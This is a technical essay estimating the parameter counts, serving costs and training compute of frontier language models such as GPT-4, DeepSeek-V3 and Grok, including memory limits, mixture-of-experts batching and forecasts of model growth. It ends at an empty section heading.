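If the leaked figures are right, GPT-4 has more total parameters than any of the 93 open models in Li's calibration set, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out three years later. But Llama 3.1 405B would have almost one and a half times GPT-4's active parameters, so it would need more arithmetic for each token despite having far fewer parameters in total.

The table shows how such comparisons change if GPT-4 was really half or twice as large as the leak suggests. Each entry is the later model's size divided by GPT-4's. The compute figures for Llama 3.1 and Grok 3 are Epoch AI's estimates of 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

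| Later model and measure | Leaked figures correct | GPT-4 half as large | GPT-4 twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, total parameters | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, total parameters | 0.87 | 1.7 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, total parameters | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3, active parameters | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, active parameters | 1.5 | 2.9 | 0.73 |
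| Llama 3.1 405B, training compute | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| Grok 3, training compute | 21 | 43 | 11 |

In every column, DeepSeek-V3 has fewer total and active parameters than GPT-4, and Grok 3 used at least ten times as much compute as GPT-4. The comparisons with Llama 3.1 are less certain, because its lead in active parameters disappears if GPT-4's active count was 46% higher than reported. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more total parameters than GPT-4 if GPT-4 had fewer than 1.6 trillion, which would be the case if Semafor's figure was right.

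An error in the leak need not affect all these measures equally. If the leak is wrong only about how many experts each token uses, the total parameter count is still 1.83 trillion, but the active count would be 166 billion with one expert per token and 499 billion with four, which is more than Llama 3.1's. With training tokens fixed at 13 trillion, training compute would change in proportion to the active count.

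GPT-4's training compute is less likely to have been double the estimate than half of it. Doubling it to 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would require 64% to 71% utilisation on the reported chips over 90 to 100 days, well above the usual range, though 42% would be enough if the run lasted five months, the longest duration Huang mentioned. Halving the estimate would mean 16% to 18% utilisation over 90 to 100 days, which is poor but possible for a run that kept failing and restarting, as GPT-4's did according to the leaked summary.

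## What does it cost to serve a model with many total parameters?

If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, OpenAI had to keep all of them in memory to answer even a one-line question, although each token used only about 277 billion. Patel and Wong argued in 2023 that the cost of serving larger models was the real barrier to building them, and that the largest companies could easily afford the training. If so, a lab might sell a smaller model even when it has the compute to train a larger one, and a decline in the size of models on sale would be weak evidence that pretraining had stalled.

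### Generating one token

A model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, then generates its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips work through the layers in order. In each layer:

1. They read the parameters that the token needs from memory.
2. They read the KV cache, which holds the numbers (keys and values) that attention calculated for every earlier token, so that the chips need not calculate them again.
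3. They do the arithmetic, about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and add the new token's keys and values to the cache.

Operators usually do this for many users' requests at once. The requests form a batch, and one reading of the parameters serves them all, but each request has its own KV cache. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture from 2026, Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX and used to design AI chips at Google, estimates how long one step takes. For a batch of B requests:

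arithmetic time = B × 2 × active parameters / FLOP per second

memory time = (bytes for all parameters + B × context length × cache bytes per token) / bytes read per second.

Memory reads and arithmetic overlap, so the step takes as long as the slower of the two. Arithmetic time depends on active parameters. Memory time has one part that depends on total parameters and another that depends on the number of requests and the length of their contexts. Pope leaves out attention's arithmetic, which also grows with context length.

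The size of the cache per token depends on the design of the attention blocks, not on the number of experts. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. The cache for a request with 100,000 tokens of context would therefore take up 7 GB with DeepSeek-V3 and 52 GB with Llama. Sixteen such requests to Llama would need more memory than its parameters do when stored at 16 bits each. Google charges about 50% more for Gemini above 200,000 tokens, presumably because reading the cache then takes longer than the arithmetic, which is the explanation given in Dwarkesh Podcast's flashcards for the lecture.

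Processing a prompt costs less per token than generating an answer, because the hardware reads the parameters once for the whole prompt. Arithmetic takes up most of the time in prompt processing, so the cost depends mainly on the number of active parameters.

### Why sparse models need large batches

With a single request, DeepSeek-V3's chips read only the 37 billion active parameters. As the batch grows, different tokens go to different experts, and the chips soon have to read nearly all of them. The model routes each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. If routing is even and independent across tokens, the probability that a token doesn't use a given expert is 31/32, and the probability that a batch of B requests leaves that expert unused is (31/32)^B. This is 78% for 8 requests and 13% for 64.

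About 654 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters belong to these experts, and every token uses the other 17 billion. The table compares the amount of data read for DeepSeek-V3 and for a dense model with 37 billion parameters, at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter.

| Requests in the batch | Share of experts in use | DeepSeek-V3, read per step | DeepSeek-V3, read per generated token | Dense model, read per generated token |
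|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 37 GB | 37 GB | 37 GB |
| 8 | 22% | 164 GB | 20 GB | 4.6 GB |
| 64 | 87% | 585 GB | 9.1 GB | 0.58 GB |
| 256 | Over 99.9% | 671 GB | 2.6 GB | 0.14 GB |
| 4,096 | 100% | 671 GB | 0.16 GB | 0.01 GB |

At 64 requests, DeepSeek-V3 reads about 16 times as much parameter data as the dense model. Real routers spread tokens less evenly than this estimate assumes, so the share of experts in use would be somewhat lower. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyses a similar DeepSeek model on 16 chips with 64 requests and finds that memory traffic limits its speed. Leaving out the unused experts reduces the estimated parameter reading by only about 13%.

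This weakens Patel and Wong's argument that sparsity made GPT-4 fast. They calculated that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not run a dense model with a trillion parameters at 33 tokens per second, which is enough for a very fast reader. Sparsity removes that limit for a single request. But if GPT-4 had 16 experts and used two per token, a batch of 16 requests would use 88% of the experts. Sparsity would still have saved OpenAI most of the arithmetic, but it would have done little to reduce the number of parameters read from memory.

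Very large batches solve the problem, because each parameter read from memory is then used for many tokens. According to Pope, a typical AI chip can use a parameter about 300 times in the time it takes to read one from memory. Ignoring the KV cache, a dense model therefore needs a batch of about 300 before arithmetic takes as long as reading. An MoE model has more parameters to read for the same arithmetic, so it needs 300 times its ratio of total to active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 5,400 requests. Pope gets 2,400 on the Dwarkesh Podcast because he assumes that 32 of the model's 256 experts are active, when the actual number is 8. He adds that operators tend to use two or three times the minimum.

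A large company can fill such batches. Pope estimates that a system with 2,000 requests per batch generates about 128,000 tokens per second, roughly a thousandth of the traffic he remembers Google announcing for Gemini. A company with few customers would pay to read the weights of experts that hardly any tokens use. For a single user running their own model, sparsity is an advantage again, because only the active parameters affect speed. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 can generate nearly 20 tokens per second on a $10,000 server with one consumer graphics chip.

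### Fitting the parameters into memory

All the parameters have to fit in the chips' memory, along with the KV caches of the whole batch. Chips in the same server or rack exchange data about eight times faster than chips in different ones, so operators prefer to keep a model within one server or rack. The standard Nvidia server of 2023 linked eight H100s with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in all. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, which data centres installed in large numbers from 2025, links 72 chips with a total of about 14 TB.

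| Model | Memory for parameters | Share of an 8-chip server (640 GB) | Share of a 72-chip rack (14 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 trillion parameters, 16 bits | 3.6 TB | 563% | 26% |
| 1.8 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 1.8 TB | 281% | 13% |
| 671 billion parameters, 16 bits | 1.34 TB | 210% | 10% |
| 671 billion parameters, 8 bits | 671 GB | 105% | 5% |

A model of GPT-4's reported size would need six of the 2023 servers at 16 bits and three at 8 bits, before storing any user's context. DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits is 31 GB too big for one of those servers. It fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's later H200 chips, which have 141 GB of memory each, and *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) ran the model on such a server.

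The rack also uses its memory more efficiently. With DeepSeek-V3 loaded at 8 bits, the H200 server has 457 GB left, enough for about 65 contexts of 100,000 tokens, or 8 per chip. The rack has room for about 1,900, or 26 per chip, because 72 chips share one copy of the parameters.

Storing parameters in fewer bits also helps. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running DeepSeek V4 Pro on a single server of H20 chips with 141 GB each, at 271 tokens per second for one request. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.6 TB at 8 bits each. The server has 1.1 TB of memory, so most of the parameters must be stored in about 4 bits.

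### Nesov's hardware limit

Vladimir Nesov argues that the memory of linked groups of chips limited total parameters more than training compute did, until 72-chip racks became common in late 2025. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, he imagines that xAI and OpenAI have both trained models with about 6 trillion parameters by January 2026. He predicts that xAI would have enough racks to serve its model to all its users at a reasonable speed and price, while OpenAI would have to restrict use or charge more.

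He later turned the argument into a forecast. Suppose users should get up to 80 tokens per second, and that the model triples its speed by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together. Each pass through the layers can then take 37.5 milliseconds. Suppose also that parameters fill half the memory and KV caches the other half. A model too big for one group can run as a pipeline, with the first layers on one group and later layers on the next, but each request must then wait for every group in turn. If T is the time a group needs to read its whole memory, and N is the number of groups, a pass takes

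(N + 1) × T / 2.

Nesov puts T at 24 milliseconds for a GB200 rack. Two racks take 36 milliseconds, which is fast enough, but three take 48, which is too slow. Half the memory of two racks holds about 27 trillion parameters at 4 bits each. For H100 servers, T is 20 milliseconds, so the limit is again two servers, but half their memory holds only 1.3 trillion parameters.

He then estimates how much pretraining compute the largest clusters could supply each year and calculates the compute-optimal number of active parameters. To get total parameters, he assumes a sparsity ratio of about 8 until 2027 and 30 from 2028, when he expects much larger racks. The parameter counts below are in trillions.

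| Year | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Most that the hardware could serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.17 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 0.53 | 4.2 | 1.1–1.3 |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 | 7.2 | 27 |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 | 10 | 20–27 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 | 30 | 83 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 | 240 | 442 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 | 650 | 1,700 |
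| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 26 | 790 | 2,900 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 | 1,400 | Not estimated |

The compute figures assume three months of pretraining at 40% utilisation and are not records of actual runs. He expects that from 2027 developers will run short of new training data, which he caps at 200 trillion tokens, perhaps half of them text. He assumes they will compensate by both repeating data and using more active parameters.

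Only in 2024 did training compute allow a larger model than the hardware could serve. However, the new racks were still scarce for most of 2025. Nesov calculates that a 7.2-trillion-parameter model, which he thinks was probably the scale of GPT-4.5, would have needed five eight-chip servers of Nvidia's B200s and reached at most 44 tokens per second. His limit for 2023 is also lower than GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters. He says speed mattered less then because models did not yet generate long reasoning before answering. The limit therefore depends on how slow a model the developer is willing to sell.

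### Objections to the argument

Pope said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that pipelines completely solve the problem of fitting a model's parameters into memory. This is compatible with Nesov's argument, because his calculation already allows pipelines and his limit comes from the time they take. Pope agrees that larger groups of chips save time, because all the chips in a group can read different parameters at once. Pipelines also don't reduce the KV cache on each chip, since keeping every stage busy takes more requests.

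Google is a harder case for Nesov because, according to Pope, it has long had large groups of linked chips. If group size was the main obstacle, Google should have been able to serve larger models before its competitors. Nesov answers that each of Google's older chips had too little memory, and that only the seventh generation, which Google is installing mostly in 2026, goes beyond Nvidia's racks.

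Erdil explains small models without assuming a memory limit. Demand rose so fast after ChatGPT that serving became a large part of a model's cost, so it made sense to overtrain smaller models. Both explanations predict small models in 2024, but Nesov also expects total parameters to rise once the racks arrive, even if developers keep active parameters low to reduce arithmetic.

Commenters on Nesov's posts raised several other objections:

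- One commenter cited Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft had more computing power in Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips than in older Hopper chips by the third quarter of 2025, so OpenAI had no need to design GPT-5 for the old ones. Nesov replied that when compute is short, a company's main model has to run on everything it has.
- The same commenter saw a contradiction between this and Nesov's admission that a model can run across several servers. Nesov said that his argument concerns incentives. A model twice as large is only somewhat better, but it might cost three times as much to serve if it no longer fits the hardware well.
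- Another pointed out that some Chinese developers were making their models smaller with little loss of quality. Nesov answered that good small models don't make large ones less feasible. He added that input made up 98% of the tokens that Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and that extra total parameters add almost nothing to the cost of input.
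- The jump from 10 trillion parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028 also surprised readers. Nesov noted that pretraining compute rises only 15-fold in that time and active parameters sixfold. With cheaper arithmetic on newer chips, he expects the cost per input token to rise about 3.3 times.

In the most technical objection, a commenter cited research in which the best ratio of training tokens to active parameters rises with compute, which would mean fewer active parameters than Nesov forecasts. Nesov prefers to take ratios from experiments and assume they stay roughly stable. For dense models he starts from Llama 3.1, at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his forecast for 2031 extends the ratio to runs more than 5,000 times larger. The later rows of his table are therefore much less certain than his account of 2024.

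### How DeepSeek spread its experts over many servers

DeepSeek served its 671-billion-parameter model on servers with only 640 GB of memory each. It used expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a unit of 40 servers, or 320 chips, for generating answers. In each layer, 256 chips hold one expert each, and the other 64 hold the shared expert and extra copies of heavily used experts. A chip that holds one expert in each of the 58 layers with experts needs just 2.6 GB of its 80 GB to store them at 8 bits per parameter. Separate units of four servers process the prompts.

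DeepSeek later cut the answering unit to 18 servers, with each chip holding two routed experts per layer, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

Pooling so many chips also creates the large batches that sparse models need. Each expert handles an average of one token in 32, so a batch needs about 8,000 requests to give each expert 256 tokens. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that DeepSeek named the larger batch as a benefit of the method. That ratio, which DeepSeek called theoretical, would mean a profit of more than five times the cost.

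Outside engineers got similar performance with the same approach. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 12 servers, each with eight H100s, that generated 22,300 output tokens per second per server. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Pope uses as an example, this comes to about $0.20 per million output tokens, excluding prompt processing.

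The main drawback is speed, because every token has to travel between servers in every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculate the best possible case. Each chip handles 32 tokens at a time, and each token goes to nine experts as a list of about 7,000 numbers. These take 1 byte each on the way out and 2 on the way back. At 50 GB per second between servers, the transfer takes

(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 billion = 121 microseconds.

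DeepSeek processes two such groups of tokens in alternation, so a layer takes 242 microseconds and all 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds. That limits each user to at most 67 tokens per second, unless the model predicts several tokens at once. With the 900 GB per second available inside a GB200 rack, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1,200 tokens per second.

The connections inside DeepSeek's servers were about four times as fast as those between them, so its engineers limited the router to experts on at most four servers for each token.

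DeepSeek's system shows that one server's memory was not a hard limit on total parameters. A lab could exceed it and still serve the model cheaply if it had enough users and accepted slower answers. Nesov agrees that the limit is soft, but doubts that DeepSeek's method would work well for the largest models, which send longer lists of numbers through more layers. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, doubling both the length of the lists and the number of layers would cut the maximum speed from 67 tokens per second to 17.

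On the newer racks, operators can spread experts widely without leaving the fast links. *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025) modelled DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, on 144 chips in groups of 36, 72 or 144. Larger groups generated answers faster, while smaller ones were generally better for processing prompts. SemiAnalysis, which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 racks, says spreading experts widely can considerably improve performance per dollar. *ISER-MoE* (2026) ran the same model at 4 bits in a rack of the later GB300 chips, using only 16 or 32 of the 72 chips to generate answers for between 388 and 2,626 requests at a time.

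## Did frontier models have fewer parameters after GPT-4?

Because a model's size affects what it costs to serve, outsiders can try to estimate its parameter count from its price and speed. Erdil did this in December 2024 for GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose developers had not published their sizes, and concluded that both were much smaller than GPT-4.

### From price and speed to parameters

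Erdil started with list prices and with output speeds for short requests:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | Not given |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | At most about 55 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | $10 | 100–150 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | About 60 |

A model that is both cheaper and faster is probably smaller. To estimate how much smaller, he used Epoch AI's internal model of serving costs. It calculates how cheaply GPT-4, or a scaled-down copy of it, could generate tokens at each speed on Nvidia H200 chips, assumed to cost $3 an hour. Faster generation costs more per token because it requires smaller batches.

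At $10 per million tokens, a chip has to generate 300,000 tokens an hour to cover its $3 hourly cost, or 83 per second across all its users. If OpenAI charges twice its costs, the chip has to generate 167 per second. Erdil looked for a scaled-down GPT-4 that could reach this output while comfortably giving each user over 100 tokens per second. Depending on the markup, he put GPT-4o at about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters. He warned that this could easily be off by a factor of 2, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* repeated the figure without the warning.

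The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker. Erdil concedes that a very well optimised system might serve the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without losing money. He bases his figure of 400 billion parameters, which he calls a guess, on the assumption that Anthropic charges well above cost and on the fact that Sonnet hardly slows down with 100,000 tokens of context. But the small slowdown may have more to do with the design of the attention blocks than with the model's size. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a test from September 2026 in which the wait for the first token grew quadratically with context length for two GPT-5.6 models, but almost linearly for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

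### Can the method recover total parameters?

The scaled-down copies keep GPT-4's ratio of total to active parameters. A copy one-eighth the size of the leaked design has 229 billion total and 35 billion active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, released later the same month, has almost the same number of active parameters, 37 billion, but 671 billion in total. If GPT-4o was built more like DeepSeek-V3, Erdil's estimate of its total parameters would be about three times too low.

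Observers could not have told the two designs apart by price, because in large batches the cost per token depends mostly on active parameters. LMSYS's system for DeepSeek-V3 generated about 2,800 tokens per second per chip, over 30 times the rate needed to break even at GPT-4o's price, although each user would have received answers more slowly than from GPT-4o.

Speed is better evidence of the total, since a large batch makes the chips read nearly all the experts at every step. Eight H200s can together read about 38 TB per second. At one byte per parameter, they need 6 milliseconds to read 229 billion parameters, which limits each user to 168 tokens per second. Reading 671 billion takes 17 milliseconds and lowers the limit to 57. GPT-4o generates 100 to 150 tokens per second, but it could still be as large as 671 billion parameters if it guesses several tokens ahead. If this triples its speed,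 as Nesov assumes in his forecast, the limit at that size rises to 171. Spreading the model over more chips would also raise the limit.

GPT-4o probably still had fewer total parameters than GPT-4. With 35 billion active parameters, it would need a sparsity ratio of 53 to reach 1.8 trillion in total, and with twice as many, it would need 26. DeepSeek-V3's ratio is 18. The evidence for a large fall in active parameters is fairly good, but the total may have fallen by much less than the ninefold that Erdil's figures imply. If GPT-4 had the 1 trillion parameters that Semafor reported, even Erdil's figure for GPT-4o would mean only a fivefold fall.

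Thompson, who maintains a table of model sizes on the website LifeArchitect, also treats price as a signal of active parameters, but gives it limited weight because profit margins vary widely between labs. When his table lists 2 trillion for a closed model, he means roughly 1 to 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion with Erdil's margin of error. Thompson cites Erdil's 200 billion figure as an outside check on his own estimate for OpenAI's o1, but Erdil calculated it for GPT-4o.

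### Obscure facts as a second measure

Li's test of obscure facts complements the evidence from price, because recall depends more on total than on active parameters. GPT-4o scored 65.4% and GPT-4 68.6%. The fitted formula converts these scores to estimates of about 390 billion and 620 billion parameters, which would make GPT-4o 63% as large as GPT-4. An eightfold reduction in parameters should have lowered its score by 14 percentage points, not 3.

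This doesn't refute the price-based estimate. Each of Li's figures could be off by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, at 90% confidence. If the errors are independent, the ratio of two figures is uncertain by a factor of about 5, which only just allows for an eighth. GPT-4 Turbo also scored higher than GPT-4, at 72.2%, but few people would conclude that it was the larger model, since OpenAI sold it for half the price.

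The method has also changed its answers a great deal. Li's first version put GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence, in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two main problems:

- The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero, which the paper said it did not do. This helped small models most, so size seemed to make less difference to the score. A large model's high score then translated into an enormous parameter count.
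- They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Many asked about researchers who share a name with another researcher.

Correcting both lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence see this as evidence that the method is fragile, and say they remain quite uncertain about the real size. Li then stopped subtracting points and dropped 89 questions, and the revised paper gives 4.7 trillion. Recall still rose with the logarithm of total parameters in all of Benjamin and Lawrence's checks.

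The estimates for Anthropic's models are close to useless. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.1 as a post-training update of Opus 4, so the two presumably have the same number of parameters. Yet Li's formula gives 49 billion for Opus 4 answering directly and 847 billion for Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning. Much of the problem is that the models decline to answer. At one difficulty level, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%.

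This also makes it hard to interpret Anthropic's price cuts. Claude Opus 4.5 launched at a third of its predecessor's price per token, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, but Li estimates that it has 892 billion parameters, almost the same number as Opus 4.1. Anthropic could have reduced the active parameters, found cheaper ways to serve the model or accepted a lower margin.

### Why labs chose smaller models

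Erdil's first reason is that demand surged after ChatGPT, which made it worth overtraining smaller models. Overtraining can raise training compute. By the DeepMind formula, a dense model an eighth of Chinchilla's size would need about 14 times as many training tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, and therefore about 1.8 times the compute.

Labs could also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output or internal calculations. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both probably distilled from larger models. Distillation can reduce the compute needed to train the small model, but someone has to train the large model first. A lab that distils may therefore use more training compute in total than before, even if the model it sells took less to train.

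The move from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law to DeepMind's also favoured smaller models trained on more text for the same compute, but it can't explain much of the shrinkage after GPT-4. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, some months after DeepMind published its results. If the leak is right, OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on more tokens per active parameter than DeepMind recommended.

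Long reasoning gives labs another reason to keep models small. If a model generates ten hidden tokens for every one the user sees, its speed and cost per token matter much more. A lab can respond by making the model smaller without reducing the compute used to train it. This consideration probably matters more for OpenAI's later models than for GPT-4o, which came out four months before the company's first reasoning model.

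Synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, lets labs use more compute per training token instead of training a larger model. The 6ND formula leaves out the compute used to generate the text, because it counts only the arithmetic of learning from it. None of these reasons requires a lab to reduce its total training compute, so small models in 2024 are weak evidence that it had stopped growing.

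### Closed models since 2024

The best evidence for larger models comes from Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models. In November 2025, he told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. That would imply 3 trillion for each of the earlier models, well above GPT-4's reported total. His figures are also a rare check on Li's method, which gives 2.1 trillion for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4.

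The table gives total parameters, with 90% ranges in brackets for estimates from recall. For GPT-4o's price-based estimate, the range is the factor-of-2 margin.

| Model | Total parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 200 billion (100–400 billion) | Inferred from price and speed |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 390 billion (120 billion–1.2 trillion) | Inferred from recall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 400 billion | Inferred from price and speed |
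| Grok 3 and Grok 4 (2025) | 3 trillion | Disclosed by Musk |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | About 7 trillion | Inferred by Nesov from likely compute |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (announced 2025) | About 2 trillion | Disclosed by Meta |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 3.0 trillion (0.9–9.6 trillion) | Inferred from recall |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2.0 trillion (0.6–6.3 trillion) | Inferred from recall |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 4.7 trillion (1.5–15 trillion) | Inferred from recall |
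| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 3.5 trillion (1.1–11 trillion) | Inferred from recall |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | 8 trillion | Press estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 10 trillion | Rumour |
| Grok 5 (unreleased) | 6 or 10 trillion | Disclosed by Musk |

The press figures deserve little trust. The estimate for Mythos 5 comes from 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* (2026), which attributes the model to OpenAI instead of Anthropic. The rumour about GPT-6 comes from an account on X, and the 华尔街见闻 article that repeats it gives the size of Spud as about 4 trillion "tokens", apparently meaning parameters.

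Active parameter counts are even less certain. PulseAugur's *State of frontier models 2026* gives 288 billion active parameters for Behemoth, close to the leaked 277 billion for GPT-4. Musk's figures cover only total parameters, so Grok 3 could have more total parameters than GPT-4 but fewer active ones.

Growth within a single company may also have been uneven. GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 76.5% on Li's test, which corresponds to about three times GPT-4's size under the formula. GPT-5.1, which replaced it three months later, scored almost exactly the same as GPT-4. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably don't share a set of parameters, because they gave the same wrong answer on fewer than 10% of the obscure questions that both got wrong. For models that do share parameters, the figure tends to be 30% to 55%. OpenAI may therefore have gone back to a smaller model in late 2025, although GPT-5.1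 may have scored lower only because it declined more questions.

### How the forecasts turned out

Erdil gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, by which he meant GPT-5 and Claude 4 or Claude 3.5 Opus, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus and hasn't disclosed the size of Claude 4, and the range for GPT-5 extends far below and far above 1.8 trillion, so the forecast can't be scored for the models he named. If the generation also includes Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, he was probably right, though Musk's disclosure is the only firm evidence.

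He also gave about a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation first came out, a period that ends around mid-2028. He thought a model with 100 trillion parameters was already technically possible, at about $3,000 per million output tokens and 10 to 20 tokens per second. An hour of continuous output would cost $108 to $216, close to the cost of hiring a person. He expected models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters to do better by reasoning for longer.

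Halfway through the period, the known sizes fit that expectation. Tenfold growth from Grok 3's 3 trillion parameters would mean 30 trillion. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), Musk said in April 2026 that xAI was training seven models at once, the largest with 10 trillion parameters. He didn't say which would become Grok 5. He had planned to release Grok 5 in early 2026, but it was still not out in December. 钛媒体 gives 2.8 trillion parameters for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and 3.5 trillion for Qwen 3.8, also Chinese.

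The research firm Omdia found even slower growth, with the parameter counts of the largest models rising only about 5% a year since 2021, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026). That figure probably depends a lot on the starting point, because Google had already built a very sparse research model with 1.6 trillion parameters by 2021. Even starting from that model, parameter counts would have had to grow 17% a year to reach Grok 3's size by 2025.

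Nesov's projections would make the 60% forecast wrong, but only in 2028, when he expects a jump to 240 trillion parameters.

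## How much did training compute grow between GPT-4 and 2025?

Training compute can grow quickly even when parameter counts grow slowly, because a developer can train a model of the same size on far more tokens. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's public list of the models with the most training compute covered 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's compute, and gave a compute figure for 25 of them. Only three of those 25 used more than three times GPT-4's compute: Grok 3, Claude Opus 4 and, narrowly, GPT-4.5.

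### Where the estimates come from

The table shows the main entries and a later figure for Grok 4 from Epoch AI's summary of its findings. The ratios use Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | Chips and duration |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 | Hardware details and benchmark scores |
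| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 | Benchmark scores |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 | Chips and duration |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | Chips and duration |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 | Reported cost |
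| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 (announced) | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 | Parameters and tokens |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 | Comparison with other models |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 | Not stated |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No figure | – | Judged to be less than GPT-4.5 |

Only Behemoth's estimate comes from disclosed parameter and token counts, the most reliable basis. Given the model's 288 billion active parameters, the estimate implies about 30 trillion training tokens. The estimate is preliminary because Meta was still training the model at the time. It is also slightly below the threefold threshold that Epoch AI elsewhere says Behemoth exceeded.

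The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is based on its training cost. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reports that Anthropic said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. At $2 per hour for an H100 and 40% utilisation, $30 million pays for 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

For closed models without such clues, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a separate S-shaped curve for each benchmark, using only reference models at least as compute-efficient as the Llama 3 family, and takes the median result. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

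We would expect an error like that for an unusually efficient model, and a very large run with mediocre scores would look like a small one. Epoch AI derived the compute from benchmark scores, so we can't tell from its estimates whether OpenAI improved its models without using much more compute. This affects all of Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI models after GPT-4, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI has no figures for GPT-4.1, o1 or o3.

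### The disagreement over GPT-4.5

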